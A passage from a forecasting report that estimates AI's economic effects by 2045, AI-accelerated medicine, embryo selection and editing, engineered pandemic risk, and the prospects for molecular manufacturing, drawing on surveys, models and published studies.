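The changes in the rapid scenario are large but not unprecedented. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and the richest tenth last owned 80% of the wealth in 1939. Labour force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the fall in participation by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to ageing. They get this by comparing the rapid and slow scenarios, so it is only a rough estimate of AI's effect.

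The ranges are wide, especially in the rapid scenario. For growth in 2050, the median 80% interval in that scenario is 1.0–7.0% among economists and superforecasters, 2.5–7.1% among the public and 2.3–9.3% among AI experts. The economists' interval for participation is 45.5–61%. Their interval for growth in 2030, with no scenario assumed, is narrower, at 1.0–4.0%. Karger and colleagues give the spread of the economists' wealth forecasts as a standard deviation, 3.7 percentage points for 2030 and 6.4 for 2050. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, the 80% intervals would be about 68–78% for 2030 and 67–83% for 2050.

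Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 took part, and just two of the participating economists came from their list of especially well-known ones. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but no adjustment can show what the people who declined would have said.

### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two people can expect different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or because they disagree about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these by splitting up the variance of all the economists' forecasts taken together. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's range, and measured how much each step added to the spread. The results for 2050 are:

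| Source of the variance | Growth | Participation | Wealth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about that outcome | 19.4% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

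The pace of AI therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variance in growth. The other 95% comes from AI's economic effect and everything else that could happen to the economy. If we leave out each person's own uncertainty and count only disagreement between people, the share due to pace is below 2%. The results for growth in 2030 are almost the same.

These figures probably understate how much the pace of AI matters, for two reasons. First, Karger and colleagues had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the forecasts with no scenario assumed, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. A disagreement about which of those two will happen therefore counts as a disagreement about economics. Second, the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may expect very different AI capabilities in 2050, and that difference also counts as a disagreement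 about economics.

The third reason is that the economists expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth in 2030 by less than 0.2 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 18%, the same change in probability would raise it by about two points. So the result holds for people who think like these economists, but it can't show whether they or someone who expects explosive growth is right.

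Knowing more precisely when AI will reach a given level would still leave most of the uncertainty about its economic effect by 2045. A forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of that effect, with its own range.

### Where 18% growth comes from

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. If some tasks will always be too complex for machines, or if society reserves some for people, machines take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and the economy grows by about 2% a year. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, machines eventually do all of them and growth rises to 18% a year, both in the version where this takes five years and in the version where it takes twenty.

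That number follows from four assumptions. Once machines can do every task, each dollar's worth of machines makes 50 cents' worth of output a year. Wear and tear takes 10 cents, and people's preference for having things sooner takes another 4. Korinek and Suh divide what is left by 2, which represents people's wish to spread their consumption evenly over time. The long-run growth rate is therefore

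(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% a year

This formula applies under full automation because the economy no longer needs scarce human workers and can double its output by doubling its machines. The 18% also depends on how much the machines produce. If a dollar of machines made 30 cents of output instead of 50, growth would be 8%.

Korinek and Suh also test what happens if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Without further improvements in technology, the economy eventually stops growing, even when machines can do everything. Automating research raises growth, and enough of it could make growth accelerate without limit in the model. The 18% is therefore one result in a very wide range.

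Wages can behave differently from output. In the twenty-year version, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In another, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on the harder tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover after about nine years. Forecasters who estimate output in 2045 therefore need to estimate separately who receives the income.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a more detailed model that gives similar results. Investment pays for chips and research, these let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth above 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They then made the model more cautious by adding uncertain investors, companies that capture only part of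 the benefit of their research, and displaced workers who can't move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% once AI could do 40% of tasks.

The main reason is that AI workers in the model can multiply much faster than human ones. Epoch AI assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, although physical work would need robots. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks and leaves out regulation that could keep some jobs for people. The model also simplifies demand. If people spend their extra income on things AI can't make cheaper, such as human care, those things become a larger part of the economy and hold growth back. The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which could raise growth.

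With its standard settings, the model also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. These are good reasons to distrust its dates. The model is more useful as evidence that growth could accelerate well before AI can do everything, if robots and adoption keep up.

### Are the economists' forecasts too low?

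In the economists' rapid scenario, AI and robots outperform people at most tasks by the end of 2030, yet economic growth rises by only about one percentage point. The small rise is unsurprising in the 2030 forecast, which covers 2025–2029, before AI and robots have fully reached those abilities. The 2050 forecast is harder to explain, because companies would have had almost two decades to use them.

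One of the survey's superforecasters thinks many of the published forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten (*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026). In a related survey, he had forecast that the American economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% interval of 11% to 85%. He argues that human-level AI amounts to very fast population growth, and that AI could speed up its own adoption by creating companies that hardly need to hire. He suspects that many participants imagined progress stopping around 2030 or stayed too close to historical growth rates. He also wonders whether the employees who had seen the most of AI's effects were too busy to reply, since only 30 of about 2,200 listed AI industry professionals took part.

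In written comments, the economists most often explained their caution by pointing to the slow effect of earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others said that growth could suffer if many people left work or society became unstable.

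These reasons explain a delay better than they explain a permanently small effect. In the rapid scenario, economists expect people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours by 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. One extra percentage point of growth is small for that much adoption, though "use" can mean anything from checking an email to handing over the whole job. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because no past economy could manufacture workers. But a tenfold correction is very large, and it requires robots, power and building permits to become available as quickly as software.

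Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently. For the rapid scenario in the 2040s, the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth therefore seems a better central estimate than the economists' 3.5%, and there seems to be a considerable chance of growth above 10%. The forecasts for 2030 don't need to be adjusted for this reliance on past data.

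The 14% probability for the rapid scenario is also out of date, at least for mental work, because much of the acceleration described in the last section came after the survey. A related panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were little different. A forecaster today should update the probability of rapid progress separately from the forecast of its economic effects.

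### A model without probabilities

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model, published by the Anthropic Institute, to calculate how the American economy would look in 2030 under different assumptions about AI. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
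| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, which is 50% × 60%, or 30%, in the extreme scenario. If AI were just as capable but people used it only as much as in the modest scenario, it would affect 10%, and the direct gain in productivity would be about a third as large. Slow adoption can therefore make a very capable AI look weaker than it is. A user can change each assumption in the model to see which ones matter.

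The scenarios don't show how likely 15.4% growth is. Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs to cover the range of published predictions, so the middle scenario isn't necessarily the most probable. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers led to results close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows what people expect, and their expectations vary widely. About 30% think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% think it will at least halve the time those tasks take.

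The model is a poor guide to 2045 because it leaves out robots, which is also the main reason it stops in 2030. It also leaves out some ways that progress in AI could speed up further AI research, so Korinek and colleagues regard the small effect on innovation it estimates as a lower limit. Its extreme scenario resembles the 18% result, but the two are not independent evidence because Korinek worked on both.

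### Twenty years at four growth rates

Small differences in growth add up over twenty years, and large ones produce very different economies. The table sets the size of the economy in 2025 at 100.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Size in 2045 | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists, no scenario assumed | 164 | 28 |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid scenario | 199 | 20 |
| 5% | Close to the AI experts' rapid scenario | 265 | 14 |
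| 18% | Korinek and Suh, full automation | 2,739 | 4 |

The 2045 economy is only 21% larger in the economists' rapid scenario than in their ordinary forecast, but growth at the 18% rate would make it almost 17 times as large as in that forecast. The ordinary uncertainty estimated earlier puts world output in 2045 at 1.3 to 2.3 times its 2025 level, a range whose top is less than twice its bottom. Whether AI and robots can replace nearly all human work, and how soon, could therefore matter much more for output in 2045 than everything else in the projection.

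The economists' own range is wider than the gap between their scenarios. Over twenty years, an economy that starts at 100 would reach 122 with 1% annual growth and 387 with 7%. Their interval was for a five-year average, though, and a twenty-year average should vary less. All of these rates are for the United States or an imaginary economy. World growth would be slower if poor countries adopted AI later, and faster if they could skip stages that rich countries went through.

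The last row is no longer possible as a forecast for 2045, because growth has been ordinary since 2025. A more realistic fast scenario has ten years of growth at 2.5% followed by ten at 18%, which gives 670, the same as 10% a year throughout. In such a scenario, each five-year delay in the start of fast growth roughly halves the size of the economy in 2045. The forecaster should therefore give a range of starting dates as well as growth rates. The starting date has to be when machines are doing most of the work, which could be many years after they become able to do it.

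## Estimating what biotechnology can change by 2045

A new medicine can begin saving adults' lives in the year it goes on sale, but changes to embryos' genes take decades to affect the adult population because the children have to grow up. A forecast for 2045 should therefore estimate the two separately, even if AI speeds up the research behind both. Engineered pandemics also need their own estimate, since one could change the world within months.

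### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct laboratory experiments, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

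Dario Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, many copies of an AI could work on them at once. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts it could make them a hundred times as often, because cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

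The tenfold figure is a guess based on successes. In hindsight, CRISPR seems like it could have been discovered sooner, but nobody has counted the ideas that looked just as promising and then failed in the laboratory. If only experiments can show which ideas work, having many more ideas would mostly lengthen the wait for laboratories.

The forecast also depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the 5 to 10 years end between 2035 and 2040, which leaves time for new treatments to spread. If it arrives in 2035, they end between 2040 and 2045, and many of the treatments would reach few patients by 2045.

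### How much faster medicines could arrive

New drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to get from the first laboratory work to approval, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a drug needs five years in the laboratory and seven years of trials and official review, using AI to make the laboratory stage ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to 7.5.

| Laboratory work | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
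|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | – |
| 6 months | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 4 years | 3 times |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 times |

Unless trials also get faster, even a huge improvement in the laboratory saves less than half of the time needed to develop a drug. AI could still increase the number of new drugs by developing more at once and choosing ones less likely to fail.

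Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics partly support him. A trial that compares two groups needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation among patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a very strong one with a *d* of 1 needs only 16. Regulators also approve strong treatments faster, and the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took nine months. Amodei thinks about a year per drug is realistic.

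The COVID vaccines could also be tested quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within months for researchers to compare the groups. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease has to wait for people in the comparison group to develop it, however good the drug is. Small trials also miss uncommon harms. If none of 16 treated patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in six. Regulators may accept that risk for people who are dying, but not for healthy people who want to age more slowly.

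Early results from AI-designed drugs are consistent with this. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib. The company says it had a candidate within about 18 months. It then took roughly three years to go from the first human dose to the end of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients, whose results were published in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

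Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the wider record in 2024 and found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed first-stage trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. But only about 40% had passed second-stage trials, which test whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. The second figure covers few drugs, all of which predate today's AI. Still, the results suggest that early AI tools were better at designing molecules than at working out what causes a disease, and Amodei's forecast depends most on the second skill.

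For a forecast of 2045, a threefold speed-up in medical progress from 2030 seems a better central assumption than a tenfold one. It would still fit about 45 years of progress into 15. A tenfold speed-up would also require faster trials, many more automated laboratories, and regulators who accept new kinds of evidence.

### What this could do to length of life

Amodei expects a compressed century of progress to cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century.

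That trend is weak evidence because much of the rise came from preventing childhood deaths, a gain that can be made only once. Amodei accepts that the next doubling would need different methods. Even curing all cancers would add only about three years to life expectancy in a country like the United States, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the death rate at every age would give each person the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 would take more than nine halvings, which would cut death rates over 500-fold. Only a treatment that slowed ageing itself could plausibly do that. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%, but researchers would need a reliable short-term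 measure of human ageing to test such drugs quickly in people.

The United Nations expects world life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, which implies about 76 in 2045. Life expectancy that year would be about 81 if AI-developed treatments made death rates a third lower than the forecast implies, and about 84 if they halved them. The treatments would have to reach most of the world to have that effect, and many will be expensive at first. A central estimate of 78, with an 80% credible interval of 75 to 85, seems reasonable if there is no catastrophe. Rich countries could see larger gains.

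Gene editing already treats some patients. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a boy born in 2024 with a dangerous metabolic disorder. Doctors used a custom-made treatment to correct one letter of the DNA in his liver cells. American regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Such treatments often cost millions of dollars per patient, and one man died in 2022 from an immune reaction to the virus used to deliver his treatment. But gene editing of this kind can help adults before 2045, and patients do not pass the changes on to their children.

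### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a fertility clinic fertilises several eggs through IVF, removes a few cells from each embryo after five or six days, and has their DNA read. A polygenic score then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait or the risk of a disease. The parents use the scores to choose which embryo to implant.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families, each choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score out of ten. The average gain was about 6 IQ points when they selected for IQ, or about ten months of schooling when they selected for education. Six points is less than the average 8-point difference between one person's results on two tests taken a month apart. Gwern's *Embryo selection* estimated a gain of about 3 points from the best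 polygenic score available in 2016, with an upper limit of 9, so better data have helped.

Each extra embryo raises the expected best score by less than the one before. If the scores of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. The table scales The Infinitesimal's 6 points to other numbers of embryos.

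| Embryos | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 15 |

Many couples get fewer than ten usable embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth, so real gains would usually be below 6 points.

How much embryo screening reduces disease risk depends on how parents use the polygenic scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that rejecting only the embryos with very high scores hardly reduces risk, whereas choosing the lowest-scoring embryo can reduce it substantially in relative terms. But if a disease affects 1% of people, halving the risk spares only one child in 200. A commentary by Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), *What's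 the use?*, concluded that the method has few benefits. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* adds that published risk reductions assume ideal conditions.

Companies already sell embryo selection based on genetic scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that one of them, Herasight, claims most customers' children will gain one to four years of healthy life. In the post's own test of Herasight's index on a set of twenty embryos, the healthiest had an advantage of 1.66 years. Even if the claim is right, nearly all of those extra years would come after 2080. There is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it, and Live Science (2026) notes that companies face little pressure to disclose the studies behind their scores.

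### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents happen to produce, but editing could in principle go much further. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated what would happen if doctors could change the ten known variants with the largest expected effects on each of five diseases.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Modelled risk after ten edits |
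|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The effects are so large because some protective variants are rare. Almost everyone carries two copies of the riskier version and so could benefit from an edit.

Visscher and colleagues describe the method as speculative. Their model assumes that each variant causes the disease, but most are only associated with disease and may simply sit near the real cause. If the two most important coronary variants had no effect, the predicted reduction in risk would drop from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. Many variants also affect several traits, so an edit that prevents one disease could cause another. New drugs may also make some edits pointless. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a comment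 by other scientists published alongside the paper, objects that the technology involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits.

Experiments since then support the critics on safety. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used base editing, which changes single DNA letters without cutting both strands, on three genes in human embryos. In June, Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the team's early results showed none of the extensive damage that CRISPR causes. In the version published in September, every cell carried the intended change in some experiments. But Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that large pieces of chromosomes sometimes went missing, though less often than with CRISPR. Some embryos also became mosaics, in which different cells carry different changes. Egli says safe clinical use is not currently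 possible.

Mosaics are a problem because a clinic can safely test only a few cells. If 10% of an embryo's cells carry a harmful change and the clinic tests five, the chance of missing it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance of an error also grows with the number of edits. If each edit has a 95% chance of working cleanly and the edits are independent, ten will all succeed 60% of the time, and forty only 13%. Egli guesses that the limit for one embryo is three to five genes, about half the number needed for a single disease in the model.

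### Eggs and sperm from other cells

A third technique, in vitro gametogenesis, would turn skin or blood cells into eggs or sperm. It could provide hundreds of embryos without surgery to collect eggs. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease and Boost IQ* reports that a Herasight executive considers it a priority for this reason. On the figures above, going from 10 embryos to 100 would raise the expected gain from 6 IQ points to about 10. A larger benefit would be that more people, including some who are infertile, could have genetically related children.

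Researchers have bred mice from lab-grown eggs, but human eggs are harder to make. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 eggs using the nuclei of human skin cells. About 9% of those it fertilised grew to the stage at which a clinic could implant them, and all had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected clinical trials to be at least a decade away. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who pioneered the work in mice, guessed that year that viable lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. Safety tests would follow, so children conceived this way may exist by 2045, but there would probably be few of them and they would probably still be young.

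### Companies, laws and dates

At least three companies have explored editing embryos to be used in pregnancies. Preventive says it is studying whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions, while Bootstrap Bio also advertises the prospect of smarter children. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. In September, Origin was still testing its technique on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*).

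Heritable editing is illegal in scores of countries, and an international treaty also prohibits it, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Briefly Noted*, a critical account of the paper by Visscher and colleagues. The American ban depends on a provision of roughly 100 words that Congress has added to a spending bill each year for about a decade, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. If Congress left it out one year, companies could apply to run such trials. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration's support for IVF and deregulation might lead to a change. Tie has suggested using state "right to try" laws instead, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). Companies could also go abroad, and Preventive has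 reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates.

Published dates for heritable editing vary widely, partly because they refer to different events.

| Who | What the date refers to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Max Berry, biotech founder, June 2025 | Implanting edited embryos abroad, with enough money | 12–24 months |
| Paula Amato, fertility specialist and now an adviser to Preventive, June 2025 | Technology ready for clinical use | 3–5 years |
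| Three gene-therapy societies, May 2025 | Research needed to understand the risks fully | "Much more than a decade" |
| Visscher and colleagues, January 2025 | Tens or hundreds of edits at once become feasible | About 30 years |

The first three estimates, which Undark reports, could all be correct. Someone could make a reckless attempt in 2027, a careful clinic could be ready by 2030, and scientists might still not understand the long-term risks in 2040. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues against any use for at least ten years, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

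The Chinese scientist He Jiankui says three children were born from embryos he edited, the first of them in 2018. Several companies are interested and 19 years remain, so there is probably about a 90% chance that someone publicly announces another such birth by the end of 2045. There is perhaps a 50% chance that at least one G20 country allows embryo editing as a regulated treatment for serious disease by then, because public opinion could shift either way. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

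### Why few adults will have edited or selected genes in 2045

About 130 million babies are born each year. Suppose that from the start of 2035, 5% of them come from embryos that were edited or selected by polygenic score. That is 6.5 million children a year, or 65 million after ten years. On the UN's central projection of 9.44 billion people in 2045, they would be 0.7% of humanity, and none would be older than ten.

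| Share of births from 2035 | Children by the start of 2045 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.5 million | 0.07% |
| 5% | 65 million | 0.7% |
| All | 1.3 billion | 14% |

The 5% assumption is generous. IVF has produced about 15 million babies since 1978, and this scenario would require almost half that number every year. Even in the United States, IVF accounted for only 2.6% of births in 2023.

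The medical need for editing is also small, since most couples at risk can use IVF to choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples almost certain to pass on one of 19 single-gene disorders. Parts of sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Editing could become common only if many parents wanted it to lower ordinary disease risks or to enhance their children.

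If each of the 65 million children gained 6 IQ points, the world average would rise by 0.04 points. Their lower risk of heart disease or dementia would have almost no effect on death rates until after 2080. Children selected today could be 18 in 2045, but there are far too few of them to matter to the economy. A scenario in which genetically enhanced adults run companies or armies in 2045 is therefore close to impossible, however fast the technology advances.

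Heritable change can still affect the world of 2045 through law, politics and expectations. A government that believed a rival was raising a more intelligent generation might subsidise selection long before anyone could measure the results. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society, told Undark that many parents may use editing reluctantly, for fear that their children will otherwise be at a disadvantage. Serious harm to a single child could instead lead to bans. The most useful outcomes to forecast are therefore how many countries allow each technique, who pays for it, and what share of births it accounts for in the countries that use it most.

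### Engineered pandemics

The same advances in biology could help someone cause a pandemic. NATO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* expects synthetic biology to have a revolutionary impact within 20 years and calls the risks of harmful use "enormous".

In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but tests suggested that it already had by the time the study appeared. The experts also judged that compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, combined with strong safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

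These yearly risks compound over the 19 years from 2027 to 2045:

| Assumption | Yearly risk | Risk over 19 years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI advance | 0.3% | 6% |
| With it, and no new defences | 1.5% | 25% |
| With it, and both defences | 0.4% | 7% |

By these estimates, the two defences matter about as much as the AI advance. But the estimates are opinions about something that has rarely or never happened, and the yearly risk will change. It could rise as AI improves, or fall as vaccines and early detection get better. Company safeguards also offer little protection when anyone can download and modify a model. A forecaster should make two conditional forecasts, one with strong defences and one without, and then estimate how likely governments are to adopt those defences.

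An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be a disaster, but it might not change the course of the world. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. If the risk were the same every year, the chance between 2027 and 2045 would be about 0.7% for the experts and 0.2% for the superforecasters. Both estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI, so the chance without new defences is probably higher. Engineered pathogens are one part of the total risk of catastrophe, which also includes war and loss of control over AI.

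## Estimating whether molecular manufacturing will arrive

Doctors already use gene editing to treat patients, but nobody has built a factory that assembles products molecule by molecule, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. A forecast for 2045 has to include the possibility because such factories might make almost anything, including weapons, quickly and cheaply. The chance that they will exist by then depends largely on AI, so the forecaster should estimate it separately for futures with and without AI that can do research.

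### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

Ordinary nanotechnology deals with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. It includes carbon nanotubes, the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and parts of computer chips. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for it in 2015.

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, does not exist. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) explains that today's nanomaterials and folded DNA don't qualify, because nobody can use them to turn a design file into an object of everyday size.

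A question about whether "nanotechnology" will transform industry by 2045 could resolve as yes because of better chips. Snodin (2022) gives a checkable definition of molecular manufacturing in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. The machinery must make a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery must produce a kilogram of goods within three days.

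### What Drexler proposed

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). His early version used swarms of microscopic robots called assemblers. The later one is a factory that could fit on a desk and would work roughly like this:

1. Tiny devices pick up simple molecules from a supply of raw material.
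2. Conveyors carry the molecules to positioning devices.
3. Each positioning device presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it forms a chemical bond.
4. Larger devices join the resulting parts into bigger ones, until the product is complete.

The factory would be fast because its parts are small. An arm a million times shorter moves a millionth as far, so it can make a million times as many movements in the same time. Drexler calculated that a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and that production systems could double themselves as quickly.

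At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become a million tonnes after 30 doublings, in about three and a half days. Even at three days per doubling, it would take three months. Shortages of power and raw materials would slow this down, but robots might take a year or two to double in number, so molecular manufacturing could speed up economic growth much more than robots could.

Molecular manufacturing could also make weapons much easier to produce. Open Philanthropy mentions new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. The best-known fear is "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the Earth's resources. Drexler thinks that this could not happen by accident and that other dangers are more likely and more immediate.

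### What the dispute with Smalley settled

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, at first admired Drexler. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he gave Drexler's books to his university's governors and imagined using two carbon nanotubes like chopsticks to pick up atoms.

By 1997 Smalley was arguing against such fingers, telling Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that they would be too fat to fit between atoms and too sticky to let go of them. A reaction also involves 10 or 20 nearby atoms, each of which can move in three directions, so a builder might have to control as many as 60 movements at once. Smalley did think the approach could work with a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip.

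Drexler and Smalley debated the idea in an exchange of letters introduced by Baum (2003) and published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that his designs had no "fingers" for gripping individual atoms. They would position whole molecules, whose own bonds keep their atoms together, much as enzymes do. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water and so can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be "very, very short".

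Drexler was right to reject Smalley's objection about fingers, because it applied to a design Drexler had not proposed. Living cells also show that molecular machines can follow a program, since ribosomes join amino acids into proteins in the order that genes specify. But ribosomes make only one type of product, and they need water. Smalley's doubt about the range of possible reactions had to be settled by experiments, and neither man had the results to do so. If only a few reactions work, someone may build a machine that makes one or two excellent materials, which would be valuable but would not change the world in the way Drexler described.

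### The 2006 review

*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), an independent assessment that the US Congress requested from the National Research Council, concluded that manufacturers could already make materials and moderately complex devices from molecules that arrange themselves. More complex products would need some way to correct errors. If each step fails one time in a million, a part that takes a million steps will be perfect 37% of the time, but one that takes ten million steps will be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts.

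The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it said that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such factories. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the tools for building the first factory did not exist.

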